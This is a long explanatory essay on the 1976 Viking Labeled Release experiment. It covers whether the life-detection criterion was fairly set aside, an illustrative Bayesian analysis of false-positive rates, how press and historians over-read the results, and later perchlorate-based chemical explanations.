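The control on Mars also had a smaller defect. The heated sample was a stored portion of the original scoop, so it differed from the first sample in age as well as temperature, and long storage alone weakened the signal. This probably didn't matter much, because at the decay rate implied by the 141-sol storage run, three weeks in the hopper would have removed between a fifth and a third of the activity, whereas the heated sample lost its rapid release completely.

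### Was it fair to set the criterion aside?

In 1992, Klein accepted that Labeled Release had satisfied the original guidelines for a positive result, but said the guidelines "did not adequately rule out artefacts". In *The Viking Labeled Release Experiment and Life on Mars*, Levin recalls with some bitterness that the results met every criterion set before the mission and that scientists "promptly discounted" them.

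Levin's objection is serious. Scientists fix a criterion in advance so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing which answer it gives. If the heated soil had kept producing gas, the team would have attributed the signal to chemistry, and probably few people would have argued that Martian microbes might survive 160 °C. If a failed test counts against life but a passed one leads to a review of the test, the experiment can never produce a positive result.

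Meeting a criterion supports the usual conclusion only if the assumptions behind the criterion hold. A home pregnancy test, for example, detects a hormone and is very accurate for the women it was designed for. If a man tests positive, his doctor doesn't conclude that he is pregnant, because some tumours produce the same hormone. Nobody would accuse the doctor of unfairly changing the criterion after seeing the result, since the test gave a correct reading in a person for whom the usual interpretation doesn't hold.

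It is generally fair to revise a criterion because of independent evidence that one of its assumptions was false, but not because the result is unwelcome. The Viking team had some such evidence. The oxygen in the Gas Exchange experiment pointed to strong oxidants in the soil, and nobody had shown that all such oxidants would survive the heating. Laboratory work on iron minerals later strengthened the case.

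About a year before the landings, the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences considered what it would mean if a biology experiment gave a positive result but the GC-MS found no nitrogen-containing organic compounds. In the passage that Klein quotes, the board saw "no rational explanation other than instrumental error" for this combination and said that it might call for "a fundamental reassessment of our models". So the board had said in advance that a positive result without organic matter would not simply count as life. But it had not foreseen the explanation that most scientists later adopted, that every instrument worked and the soil was chemically reactive.

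The Labeled Release team set a good example of how to revise a test when it switched to milder heat at Utopia, because it applied the change to new samples and did not reinterpret an old one. The signal still dropped sharply, which favoured life by the reasoning behind the change. Levin and Straat could fairly say that their experiment had passed both the original test and the revised one. But the revised test had the same weakness as the original, because a sufficiently fragile chemical could pass both.

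So Klein was justified in withdrawing the label "positive", but this only changed the result from "detected" to "inconclusive". A flaw in the criterion removes a reason to believe in Martian life without giving a reason to disbelieve in it. Klein relied on the other instruments when he wrote that the signal "almost certainly" represented an artefact: the oxidants suggested by Gas Exchange and the missing organic matter. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*, a review connected with the European ExoMars rover, concludes that without such additional information scientists would have read the Labeled Release data as proof of biological activity.

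### Putting numbers on the argument

Probability theory helps show how much depends on each assumption. The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates of the chance that Mars has life.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 Mars-like planets, 1 per cent, or 100, have microbes in their soil. A lander on each planet runs the Labeled Release experiment with its heat control. The experiment detects life, where it exists, 90 per cent of the time, so 90 of the 100 planets with life pass. If lifeless soil passes 1 per cent of the time, a rate that someone might infer from tests on Earth, 99 of the 9,900 lifeless planets also pass. A scientist who knows only that a planet has passed should put the chance of life there at 90 out of 189, or about 48 per cent.

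If reactive and heat-sensitive chemicals were common on planets of this kind, so that half of all lifeless soils passed, the number of lifeless planets that pass would rise from 99 to 4,950. The chance of life on a planet that passed would fall to 90 out of 5,040, or about 1.8 per cent, even though the experiment gave the same reading in both cases.

A convenient way to express this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the property is present than if it is absent:

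likelihood ratio = P(result | life) / P(result | no life)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With the Earth-based rate, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. With the pessimistic rate, it is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, which is very weak evidence. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025) call the same quantity "detectability" in *Life on the Edge*, their analysis of how to search for life on planets around other stars.

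The ratio is useful partly because people can agree on it even when they disagree about how likely life on Mars was to begin with. A ratio of 1.8 raises a sceptic's estimate from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent, and an optimist's from 20 per cent to 31 per cent. They still disagree about Mars, but they can agree that the experiment should not have changed either estimate very much.

The procedure's false-positive rate is the probability that a lifeless soil reacts with the nutrient, multiplied by the probability that heating then stops the reaction. If seven in ten lifeless soils reacted, and heating stopped the reaction in seven in ten of those, the rate would be 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Both probabilities seemed low on Earth. The oxygen released in the Gas Exchange experiment made it much more plausible that lifeless Martian soil would react, and most of the argument between Levin and his critics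 is about whether heating would stop such a reaction.

### How much did the missing organic matter count for?

The same calculation can include the GC-MS result. Of the 189 planets that passed when the false-positive rate was 0.01, 90 had life and 99 did not. If the instrument would detect organic matter on 99 per cent of planets with life, it would find none on only about one of the 90. If we also assume for the moment that it finds none on any of the 99 lifeless planets, a null result lowers the chance of life from 48 per cent to about 1 per cent. This is close to Soffen's conclusion that the missing organics ruled out life.

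If the instrument would detect organic matter on only 10 per cent of the living planets, it finds nothing on 81 of the 90. The chance of life after a null result is then 81 out of 180, or 45 per cent, so the search for organics has hardly changed the estimate. A detection rate of 10 per cent would have seemed absurd in 1976, but it is easier to take seriously now because a salt found on Mars in 2008 probably concealed organic matter during the heating, according to *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars*.

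The table gives the chance of life, starting from 1 per cent, for a wider range of invented false-positive rates.

| Rate at which lifeless soil passes | After the Labeled Release result | After a null GC-MS result, if the chance of detecting organics is 0.99 | After a null GC-MS result, if the chance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 8% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.9% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.09% | 8% |
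| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.02% | 1.6% |

The same readings are therefore compatible with anything from near certainty that there is life to near certainty that there is none. The cells differ in their assumptions about how Martian soil behaves without life and how well the GC-MS could detect the remains of microbes, and in 1976 nobody had measured either.

The assumption that a lifeless planet would always give a null GC-MS result is not quite right, because meteorites should have delivered organic matter whether or not there was life. If something was destroying that matter, it could also have destroyed the remains of microbes, which is a reason to lower the 0.99.

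The calculation also multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the Labeled Release result does not help predict the GC-MS result once we know whether the planet has life. That is doubtful for Mars, because a single oxidant could have produced both results.

Suppose half of all lifeless soils contain an oxidant that always gives the gas signal and always leaves nothing for the GC-MS to find. The other half never give the signal, and the GC-MS finds nothing in half of them. Lifeless soil then gives the signal with probability 0.5 and a null GC-MS result with probability 0.75. Multiplying these gives a 0.375 chance of getting both, but the true chance is 0.5, because every soil with the oxidant gives both results. Treating the results as independent would therefore understate how well the chemical explanation fits. Arthur and colleagues similarly note that finding ozone in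 a planet's atmosphere adds little once astronomers have found oxygen, because ozone is unsurprising where there is oxygen.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Some philosophers and astrobiologists doubt that anyone can responsibly estimate the false-positive rate. In *Confidence of Life Detection*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues base their case on unconceived alternatives, explanations that nobody has thought of when the result is interpreted. Ruling out every known lifeless cause of a signal is reassuring only if researchers have looked hard for lifeless causes. If they have hardly begun, their failure to think of another mostly reflects how little research has been done.

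Researchers have often found that apparent signs of life could have arisen without it. In the 1950s the astronomer William Sinton saw a pattern in light from Mars and judged it extremely likely that plants grew there, but the pattern turned out to come from heavy hydrogen in Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 McKay and colleagues argued that a set of features in a Martian meteorite, taken together, was good evidence of ancient microbes. Over the following decades, other researchers worked out how each feature might have formed without life. In 2016 a team ruled out non-biological origins for some structures in very old Greenland rocks, but a plausible non-biological origin was published two years later.

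Viking was near the unexplored end of the scale, because the team wrote its rule with no data on the chemistry of Martian soil. Soon after the results arrived, scientists were proposing oxidants, iron catalysts and reactive clays. That they found new candidates so easily suggests how little anyone had looked beforehand. However, Klein cites a 1974 paper in connection with the idea that hydrogen peroxide forms in the Martian atmosphere, so that part of the leading explanation was in print before launch. The difficulty was partly a failure to connect this known possibility with the heat control.

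Vickers and colleagues reject putting 0.5 into the formula to express ignorance, because it treats a guess as knowledge. Using a range is more honest, but someone who has no idea would have to allow anything from 0 to 1. In the example of the 10,000 planets, that puts the chance of life after a positive result between 0.9 and 100 per cent. Vickers and colleagues instead recommend that a panel of experts state its confidence in words, from low to very high, after judging the evidence and how far the scientific community agrees about it.

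They don't claim that doubt of this kind is always reasonable. Kyle Stanford, the philosopher most closely associated with the problem, accepts that people are often right to believe they have considered all the plausible explanations. To use an example from Arthur and colleagues, nobody who saw a herd of elephants on Mars would suspect that an unknown mineral explained what they saw.

Scientists can't avoid estimating how often lifeless soil would pass the test. Anyone who decides whether to send another life-detection mission, or whether to call a result "almost certainly" an artefact, relies on such an estimate. Arthur and colleagues concede that the rate is very difficult to obtain, but they think researchers can approach it by modelling lifeless planets, since physics and chemistry are the same everywhere. They consider it a more promising target than sensitivity, which depends on what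 unknown organisms do. A panel that uses the verbal scale to report "medium confidence" has also had to judge how likely it is that an unknown explanation exists. Vickers and colleagues say that this judgement enters implicitly. That makes it harder for an outsider to see and challenge.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than they seem to. Arthur and colleagues think that statistical figures for a single planet would be somewhat contrived, and that acceptance is more likely to come through some kind of consensus. Vickers and colleagues want much more research into lifeless processes that imitate life, which a better estimate of the rate also requires.

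Even without knowing the false-positive rate, we can use the formula to work out how low it would have to be for a positive result to make life more likely than not. With a starting chance of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.9, fewer than about one in 110 lifeless Martian soils could pass. To establish this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, the team would have needed about 330 samples that were representative of Mars and known to be lifeless, and none could have passed. It had no such samples in 1976. Klein could have said that false positives were rare in the soils his team had tested, and that nobody yet knew how common they would be on Mars.

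## What was the public told, and how was it over-read?

The Viking scientists had very little time to decide how to describe their results to the public. Patricia Straat, who ran the Labeled Release experiment with Levin, recalls in Scientific American's *Looking for Life on Mars* that the first data came in at about 7:30 in the evening on July 30, 1976. When she saw the printout, she said, "Oh my God, it's positive." She and Levin gathered the biology team to interpret the data, which they had to report at a press conference the next day. The team's own rule was that nobody could call the signal biological without the heated control, which was still about two weeks away.

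### Reporting results as they arrived

At the July 31 briefing, according to *On Mars*, project manager James Martin reminded reporters that for seven years Viking's policy had been to give them data as soon as it had any. Silence would have caused problems too. Klein had to use part of the briefing to deny a rumour that the biology instrument was "sick, dead in the water".

The imaging team had already seen how a quick release could mislead the public. It had to release the first colour picture within eight hours of receiving it. The raw image had a reddish sky, which the team didn't trust, so it adjusted the colours until the sky was grey, and printing then turned the sky bluish. Reporters were delighted with such an Earth-like scene. When James Pollack, a member of the team, told them the sky was really pink, some of them booed. The corrected picture came out five days after the first,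 and newspapers followed it with stories about scientific fallibility. The team could settle the sky's colour with the help of a colour chart mounted on the lander, but the biologists had nothing comparable for their signal.

Klein presented two separate findings on July 31. He called the oxygen in the Gas Exchange experiment "preliminary evidence for a very active surface material", which he put down to "some chemical or physical entity" in the soil. He warned that it might mimic some aspects of life. He said the radioactivity in the Labeled Release experiment "to a first approximation would look very much like a biological signal", but that the active soil was a reason to view this result "very, very carefully". Levin, who thought it much too early to speak of a positive response, called the result "very interesting, be it biological or non-biological".

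A week later, on August 7, Horowitz reported the first signal from Pyrolytic Release. He said that life was one of several possible explanations and that he hoped to exclude all but one by the end of the mission. He also complained about "having to work in a fishbowl like this". He told the reporters that in normal science his team would have spent three more months in the laboratory before giving the answer. Three months was too optimistic, but if the scientists had waited that long, the public would have heard about all four instruments and the heated controls at the same time.

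Klein's public judgement changed a good deal that week. On the day of Horowitz's complaint, he told reporters that the chances of the Labeled Release activity being biological were "very, very remote", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Mars life hope again*, which *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, printed on August 9. He had a reason for doubt, because a second dose of nutrient had just failed to produce a new burst of gas. But the heated control had not yet run, and when it did, the result met the criterion for life. A reader who relied on Klein's impressions would have gone from "very much like a biological signal" to "very, very remote" before learning of that result.

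The team's formal statements were steadier. Its first paper, *The Viking Biological Investigation*, which *Science* received on September 6, left open both chemical and biological interpretations and said that the results so far "do not allow a decision regarding the existence of life".

At a congressional hearing on September 29, published as the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Briefing on Mars Exploration* (1976), Klein explained what would have counted as a positive result. In the Labeled Release experiment, fresh soil had to release at least ten times as much radioactive gas as heated soil. In Pyrolytic Release, Peak 1 had to be less than 500 times Peak 2, and heating the soil had to reduce Peak 2. The first Pyrolytic Release run on Mars gave raw readings of 7,421 counts per minute for Peak 1 and 96 for Peak 2, a ratio of about 77. In the heated sample, Peak 2 fell to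 15.

By that reckoning, both Labeled Release and Pyrolytic Release had passed, though later Pyrolytic Release runs undermined the second pass. Even in September, Klein told the committee that the two results "cannot be said to be conclusive at this time" and that Mars had forced his team to develop additional criteria. Carl Sagan, an astronomer on the imaging team, called life on Mars "an open question".

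The members heard all this in a 50-minute hearing, and the chairman interrupted Klein to say that a vote was under way and ask him to speed up. Klein had already skipped the criteria for Gas Exchange, and he now skipped most of his chart of the remaining experiments. He did say that one of them, a sterilisation at lower temperature, could "definitely rule out" living organisms. The experiment did not rule them out, and Klein later acknowledged that none of the follow-up experiments had.

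In November, Klein and other NASA scientists held a press conference in Washington to sum up. According to Time, they concluded that it was "impossible to say that there was or was not life" on Mars. This was still NASA's official position when the magazine reported it early in 1977.

### Reading life into the results

Some of the over-reading began before any results. Time's *Mars*, written before the biology data came in, predicted unprecedented excitement if Viking found "any indications of growth, metabolism or respiration" in the soil. Its next sentence discussed what the existence of a Martian organism would prove, as though an indication and an organism were the same thing. NASA had encouraged such hopes. Although the two landers could sample only the top few centimetres of soil, it told the public that Viking "may also settle" whether Mars once had a rich variety of life that later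 died out.

Bruce Murray, who directed the laboratory that hosted the briefings, argued publicly against raising expectations about such a hostile planet, and Sagan accused him of pessimism. "Whatever we get, there's going to be a raging controversy," Klein predicted in *Amerikai Magyar Szó* (1976), a Hungarian-American newspaper.

After the July 31 briefing, Time opened its report by calling the news "an electrifying announcement". It quoted Klein as saying that there was preliminary evidence of a very active surface material, and that "it looks at first indication very much like biological activity." According to *On Mars*, the first remark was about oxygen that Klein attributed to something chemical or physical, and the second was about a different experiment. When the remarks are run together, "it" seems to refer to the active soil, and the oxygen becomes evidence for life. Klein may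 have said something close to Time's version elsewhere in the briefing, but the magazine's opening leaves out his call for great care.

Other coverage was more restrained. Under the headline "Mars life hope again", NZPA-Reuter quoted the scientists in the second paragraph as saying, "We have not found life on Mars." The headlines in Science News, a weekly magazine, matched the evidence fairly closely. *Viking's Life Search* (1976), published on August 14, had the subtitle "Tantalizing Signs and an Agonizing Wait". Two weeks later, when the result of the heated control had probably arrived, the magazine ran *Viking's Life Experiments* (1976) with the subtitle "Pointing toward Biology". By November 6 it was running "Still Seeking the Martians".

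*Vikings search for life on Mars*, a page on the popular reference site daviddarling.info, claims that the world's press seized on the early results "as virtual proof of life". These reports are a small sample, but none of them goes that far, and they exaggerated mainly through what they emphasized.

Robert Jastrow, a physicist who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was probably the most prominent scientist at the time to favour life as the explanation. In an article for *Natural History*, which Time quoted in advance, he wrote that the experiments had contradictory elements but seemed to show that "life, or some process closely imitating life, exists on Mars today". Read literally, this hardly differs from NASA's position, since the chemical explanation proposes a process that closely imitates life. Most readers probably noticed the word "life" and took the rest as ordinary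 scientific caution.

Jastrow thought peroxides could not easily account for the Pyrolytic Release results. He also pointed out that soil at the second site released less oxygen than soil at the first but gave a stronger sign of microbial activity. If one peroxide had caused both signals, they should have fallen together. Time reported that for Jastrow and several others this left biology as "the logical alternative". The comparison is good evidence against a single chemical agent, but it doesn't exclude two. Soffen said it was possible to write chemical equations for every result, but he admitted that this was not enough because scientists still needed "a natural as opposed to a blackboard explanation".

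Levin later went further than Jastrow. Straat says that in 1976 neither she nor Levin was convinced they had found life, and they could say only that the result was consistent with it. In the mid-1990s Levin decided that the evidence for life was sufficient, because nobody had found a suitable non-biological agent to explain the result. Straat disagreed for four or five years, until reports of traces of water on Mars changed her mind, though she still regards the missing simple organic molecules as a caveat.

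The long, unsuccessful search for a chemical explanation is some evidence for life, provided that chemists searched hard and in the right places, but it can't support a conclusion as strong as Levin's. In his 2019 Scientific American article, *I'm Convinced We Found Evidence of Life on Mars in the 1970s*, he wrote that the Viking curves "signaled the detection of microbial respiration" and said of evidence against the possibility of life on Mars that "there is none". He also wrote that thousands of runs on Earth had never given a false positive. That is true only of the full procedure with its heated control, and the dispute is about whether that control would work on Martian chemicals.

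### How "cannot say" became "no life"

The negative over-reading, that Viking had shown Mars to be lifeless, was quieter and lasted longer. An early example, a late-1977 text on the National Space Society's website, reports an "increasing consensus" that the Viking tests "give no evidence for Martian life". It calls this an apparent victory for the biologist Lynn Margulis and the chemist James Lovelock, who had predicted a lifeless planet from the composition of its atmosphere. "No evidence for life" is a reasonable summary if it means that the signals didn't establish life. But calling the result a victory for their prediction treats the lack of evidence for life as evidence that Mars is lifeless, which an inconclusive test can't provide.

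Even careful historians describe the inconclusive result as an absence of life, seemingly without noticing the change. *On Mars*, NASA's official history, quotes Klein as saying that it would be very difficult for him to "come out and say that there is no life on Mars", and that this would not be a scientific conclusion. Yet some twenty pages earlier, the historians themselves write that "the absence of life was a blow to many".

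Launius (2012), in *Venus-Earth-Mars*, describes the results accurately at first, then in phrases that are each only slightly stronger than the one before. He first writes that the experiments gave "no clear evidence for the presence of living microorganisms" near the landing sites. In the next sentence he reports that, according to the mission's biologists, Mars was "self-sterilizing", a conclusion that Levin never accepted and Klein would not have stated so firmly. In the following paragraph he calls the results "negative", and he then discusses how scientists coped with the "failure to find evidence of life".

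Short summaries leave even less room for doubt. A set of slides on the National Academies website lists Pyrolytic Release as "negative for life" with "one anomalous positive", although seven of its nine runs gave a statistically significant signal. A SpaceRef retrospective describes the Labeled Release result as a false positive and calls this the consensus view. That term assumes there was no life in the soil. A 2016 Anchorage Daily News headline, *NASA's 1976 Viking mission to Mars did everything right except find life*, is true, but like NASA's current statement that neither spacecraft found traces of life, it invites readers to conclude that there was none.

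The negative conclusion in these writers' accounts had support among Viking's own scientists. Soffen reluctantly decided that life on Mars was unlikely, and Horowitz came to believe that there was no life in the solar system beyond Earth. Horowitz conceded that nobody could prove the reactions were not biological, but added that nobody could prove the rocks at the landing sites weren't living things that looked like rocks. He said people had learned from centuries of experience not to reason this way.

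Horowitz was right that a bare possibility deserves little weight. But his comparison with rocks is unfair to Labeled Release, because the rocks had shown no sign of life, while the soil had passed a test that the mission's own biologists designed. He could reasonably judge life very improbable, but later summaries often present such a judgement as something the instruments measured.

### Why careful wording did not prevent this

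Part of the trouble was the official wording. "Impossible to say that there was or was not life" was accurate, but it had been just as accurate before launch, so it didn't tell anyone what Viking had learned. Klein, for example, thought the mission had ruled out large numbers of ordinary soil bacteria at both sites, and most of his colleagues considered a chemical explanation more likely than a biological one. The official position included neither judgment, so readers had to get an overall impression from somewhere else.

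Klein did better in a later remark quoted in *On Mars*, saying that life was certainly "not rampant" on Mars, but there might be "some scraggly form of life" for which the team hadn't found the right nutrients, place or temperature. This is no less cautious than the November statement, and a listener can learn from it which kinds of life the results count against.

The biology team used "positive" to mean that a result had met a criterion, but Time told readers that the word "translates as evidence of life processes". Klein had said before the landing that a false positive was extremely unlikely, which made Time's translation seem reasonable. He therefore seemed to be backing down when he later said that two positive results were not conclusive.

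The order of the results also mattered. The encouraging signals came first, on July 31 and August 7. The GC-MS result that mattered most, the failure to find organic compounds at 500 °C, came on August 12. One observer had described this instrument as the court of appeals for the biology experiments, so its result was easy to take as final. According to daviddarling.info, Soffen joked that all the signs suggested life, "but we can't find any bodies". People on both sides still tell the story in this order. In Levin's version, the experiment detected life and NASA then dismissed the detection because of the missing organic matter. The National Space Society similarly wrote in a retrospective that another instrument found no organic matter and so "scientists concluded life was not present".

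The order of the two results should not affect the conclusion, because the odds after both are the same whichever arrives first, provided that the calculation allows for any connection between them. If the GC-MS results had come in July and the Labeled Release results in August, the same evidence might well have been remembered as a surprising revival of the case for life.

Finally, qualifications disappeared as people retold the results. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or even careless, because a headline has room for only a few words and a lecture slide for one line on each experiment. "Did not find life" is true, and it is shorter and easier to remember than "obtained a signal that life or an unidentified chemical could have caused." Klein's warnings were especially easy to lose because he gave the finding in one sentence and the caution in another, so a reporter could quote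 the first without the second. The caution would have been harder to leave out if he had said in one sentence that the soil gave off gas as living soil does, and as soil containing peroxide might.

The scientists reported the result reasonably well, apart from a few loose remarks, and both over-readings happened anyway. Accurate wording protects the people who issue a statement from the charge of misleading anyone, but readers several retellings later may still not know what the result was, particularly when the accurate version contains nothing definite to repeat.

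### The effect on later missions

No later mission to Mars has carried a test for metabolism. Levin called this inexplicable, and Straat thinks NASA should have sent a second Viking to verify the Labeled Release result and study it further. In their view, NASA treated an unresolved result as a negative one and stopped looking for life.

Launius argues that Viking's backers oversold the chance of finding life, and that the disappointment contributed to a long gap in exploration. NASA didn't launch another spacecraft to Mars until 1992, and it lost contact with that one, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The timing fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. *On Mars* records no serious complaints about the mission, and a *New York Times* editorial of November 1976 said that Viking had revolutionised the study of the planet. SpaceRef quotes the opposite view to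 Launius's, that the controversy "helped push for continued Mars missions and landers".

There was also a scientific case for not repeating the test. Klein (1992) argued that scientists had to understand the Martian environment before they searched for life there again. He attributed the wide variety of life-detection methods proposed before Viking to how little anyone knew about Mars. To run another metabolism test, scientists would have had to guess again what Martian organisms might eat and design another control without knowing which chemicals it had to exclude. Klein later helped write a NASA strategy for Mars, published by SpaceRef, with separate sections on the chemistry that precedes life and on the search for extinct life.

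The lack of a second test therefore doesn't show that NASA misread the first. An agency that believed Mars was lifeless might have stopped testing for metabolism, but so might one that considered the result inconclusive and wanted to know why. Klein's reasoning is strong against flying the same instrument again, but weaker against flying one designed to resolve the ambiguity, such as the one Levin and Straat proposed. Their revised experiment would give the soil the left-handed and right-handed forms of a nutrient separately. Levin argued that living things distinguish between the two forms and non-biological reactions don't, so a strong preference for one would be hard to attribute to peroxide.

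Understanding the Martian environment first was also meant to prepare for another search for life. *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars* (Grossman, June 2026) reported that the agency's changing priorities had left the future of that search uncertain.

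## What has been learned since, and why is the question still open?

In May 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander arrived in the Martian arctic, where it mixed soil with water and measured what dissolved. Cowen reported in *Science News* in 2010 that most of the chlorine was in the form of perchlorate. The soil was about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent perchlorate by weight, far more than desert soils on Earth usually contain.

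Perchlorate, an ion of one chlorine atom and four oxygen atoms, barely reacts with organic matter in the cold. When heated, often above about 400 °C, it breaks down and releases reactive oxygen, which burns organic molecules to carbon dioxide. The reaction also leaves small amounts of chlorine compounds. The GC-MS heated soil to 500 °C to detect organic matter, so if the soil at the Viking sites contained perchlorate, the heating may have destroyed most of the organic matter before it could be detected. The chloromethane and dichloromethane that the team attributed to contamination could have been products of that reaction.

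According to Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2026), in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, the Viking chemists considered whether nitrate might burn organic matter in the oven, but apparently nobody thought of perchlorate. Bains (2013), in *Martian Methyl Chloride. A lesson in uncertainty*, points out that chemists in 1976 knew perchlorate mainly as an ingredient of rocket fuel. Perchlorate was an unconceived alternative, but it explained a missing signal rather than a false one.

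### Was there organic matter in the soil after all?

Navarro-González, Vargas and colleagues (2010), in *Reanalysis of the Viking results suggests perchlorate and organics at midlatitudes*, tested the idea on Chilean desert soil that contained organic matter. They added a little perchlorate and analysed the soil as Viking had. According to JPL's *Missing Piece Inspires New Look at Mars Puzzle*, they found the same chlorine compounds that Viking had detected. *Viking landers did detect organics on Mars* (2011) reports their resulting estimates of organic carbon in the Martian soil, which were 1.5 to 6.5 parts per million at the first landing site and 0.7 to 2.6 at the second.

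Viking measured only parts per billion of the chlorine compounds. But in Cooper (2026), *Did the Viking missions discover life on Mars 50 years ago?*, Benner says that about 99 per cent of the carbon in this reaction turns into carbon dioxide, so a faint trace of these compounds can indicate much more organic matter.

In 2011 Biemann, who had led the original search, and Bada published a comment disputing the reanalysis, and Navarro-González and McKay published a reply. Navarro-González and colleagues also issued a correction that year. Bains objects that the Chilean soil released the chlorine compounds only at higher temperatures than the Martian soil had. McKay, Quinn and Stoker (2025) describe the same data in a way that is hard to reconcile with this. In *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited*, they write that on Mars the compounds appeared only at 500 °C, which would leave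 a much smaller mismatch.

On the way to Mars, each spacecraft heated an empty oven and found traces of solvent from Earth but neither of the two chlorine compounds, which is evidence against ordinary contamination. Something on Mars must have helped produce them, though not necessarily Martian carbon. The empty ovens contained no perchlorate, and residues from Earth might have turned into chloromethane only when heated alongside Martian soil.

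The Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, showed that this was a real possibility. It found perchlorate in Gale Crater, about 5,600 kilometres from Phoenix, and detected chlorine compounds when it heated the soil. Its team attributed the carbon in the first compounds detected to material the rover had brought with it. Curiosity later found Martian organic matter in ancient lake sediment, at many parts per million.

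In 2018 Guzman and colleagues found another compound, chlorobenzene, in the Viking data. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* treats it as a likely product of Martian organic matter reacting with perchlorate or similar salts. Spacek and colleagues agree that such compounds can contain Martian carbon, but add that the compounds don't show which molecules the carbon came from.

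Nobody has measured perchlorate at either Viking site. It is reasonable to expect some there, since rovers and landers have found it in places far apart on Mars. But *Remarks on Life Feasibility on the Red Planet* (2025) reports that levels can differ greatly between spots close together, and some soils that Curiosity tested had too little to detect. The argument from the chlorine compounds is also partly circular, because the 2010 study used them as evidence for both perchlorate and organic matter.

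Contamination alone is now the weaker explanation. Soffen's "no organics on Mars, no life on Mars" no longer follows from the data, because the GC-MS could easily have missed the remains of microbes. That lowers one of the two unknown rates in the earlier calculation and weakens the case against life. It doesn't strengthen the case for life, because meteorites could have supplied a few parts per million of organic carbon. Benner overstates the finding in *The Viking Experiments on Mars* by writing that the GC-MS "detected large amounts of organic molecules".

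### How a tentative explanation hardened

Bains traces how scientists' descriptions of the chlorine compounds changed. In 1977 Biemann's team wrote that the chloromethane "could conceivably be indigenous to Mars", but they tended to believe it came from Earth. In 1978 a scientific committee mentioned only "traces attributable to terrestrial contaminants". By 1979 Biemann was calling the compounds contaminants "known to be present in the two instruments", and other reviewers had written that the instruments detected the contaminants in the expected amounts. By the late 1990s some summaries said simply that Viking had found no organic compounds.

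Benner and colleagues blame a table in the 1976 *Science* paper by Biemann's team, which listed chloromethane under "Terrestrial contaminants". They describe this as a change from the team's more careful data paper, but the table was published a year before that paper. Biemann's team had become more cautious in print, but later writers repeated the earlier label.

Nobody had tested the team's explanation either, which was that traces of methanol and hydrogen chloride might have reacted in the oven. Bains calculates that at 200 °C this would have taken at least 1,000 seconds, even with an efficient industrial catalyst, but the oven stayed hot for only 30 seconds. More methanol would have sped up the reaction but left a large excess, which the instrument would have detected. He thinks nobody explored the reaction because it was the only explanation anyone was considering.

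### Chemical explanations for Labeled Release

Perchlorate doesn't directly explain the Labeled Release signal. *The Oxygen Release Instrument* (2019) notes that perchlorate is too stable under that experiment's conditions. But cosmic rays slowly break it down into more reactive products.

In 2013 Quinn and colleagues imitated this with intense gamma rays. The irradiated perchlorate contained trapped oxygen, which escaped when the salt got wet, much as oxygen had in the Gas Exchange experiment. It also contained hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. The hypochlorite reacted with alanine, one of the labelled nutrients, to form chloroalanine. This broke down and released radioactive carbon dioxide in a curve like the one from Mars. If each alanine molecule lost one carbon atom, the two mirror-image forms together would account for two labelled positions, the minimum the Martian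 signal seemed to require.

McKay and colleagues build on this work to give what is probably the best non-biological account of the mission. They list nine puzzling results, all from the GC-MS, Gas Exchange and Labeled Release. Perchlorate in the oven explains the missing organic matter and the chlorine compounds, and trapped oxygen explains the Gas Exchange result. Hypochlorite explains why the Labeled Release signal disappeared after heating to 160 °C and weakened after heating to about 50 °C. The account also fits the result from soil under a rock, because cosmic rays pass through rock that would block ultraviolet light.

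The remaining puzzle is why soil lost its Labeled Release activity during months in the hopper. Nobody has reproduced this loss with hypochlorite. McKay and colleagues suggest that hypochlorite was barely stable in the ground and decayed under the different conditions inside the lander, which nobody knows in enough detail to copy. This is plausible, but they devised it to fit a known result. Their claim that perchlorate can explain all nine results is therefore stronger than their evidence.

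Benner and colleagues doubt that enough hypochlorite could have built up in the first place. The gamma rays in the laboratory were many orders of magnitude more intense than the radiation on Mars, because Quinn's team wanted to squeeze millennia of exposure into a short experiment. This sped up the formation of hypochlorite but gave it little time to decay. If radiation produces an amount *P* each year and hypochlorite decays at a rate *k* per year, the amount in the soil levels off at:

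N = P / k

Bleach has a shelf life of a year or two. If hypochlorite in Martian soil decayed that fast, the soil would never hold more than the amount produced in a few years, no matter how long it was exposed.

But a bottle of bleach is much warmer and wetter than Martian soil. The Viking heating and storage runs suggest that whatever released the gas lasted about two months on average at 15 °C and a few hours at 46 °C. If the same trend continued at lower temperatures, it would last roughly 500 to 5,000 years at −20 °C, so it could lose its activity in a warm hopper and still last a long time in cold ground. This is a long extrapolation from two temperatures, and it doesn't identify the substance. Benner and colleagues propose measuring how quickly hypochlorite decays inside perchlorate crystals, which would test their objection directly.

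McKay and colleagues also discuss other oxidants, and each has at least one serious difficulty.

| Proposed oxidant | What supports it | What it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen peroxide | Reproduces the shape of the gas curve | Concentrated peroxide decays far too slowly at 50 °C, while iron in the soil should destroy it quickly |
| Superoxides | Radiation produces them in Mars-like soil without perchlorate | Calcium superoxide did not reproduce the gas curve |
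| Peroxonitrite | Ultraviolet light can make it from nitrate, which Curiosity found | Mars seems to have too little nitrate to account for the signal |
| Hypochlorite | Reproduces the gas curve and fits the effects of heat | The loss during storage; how enough could build up |

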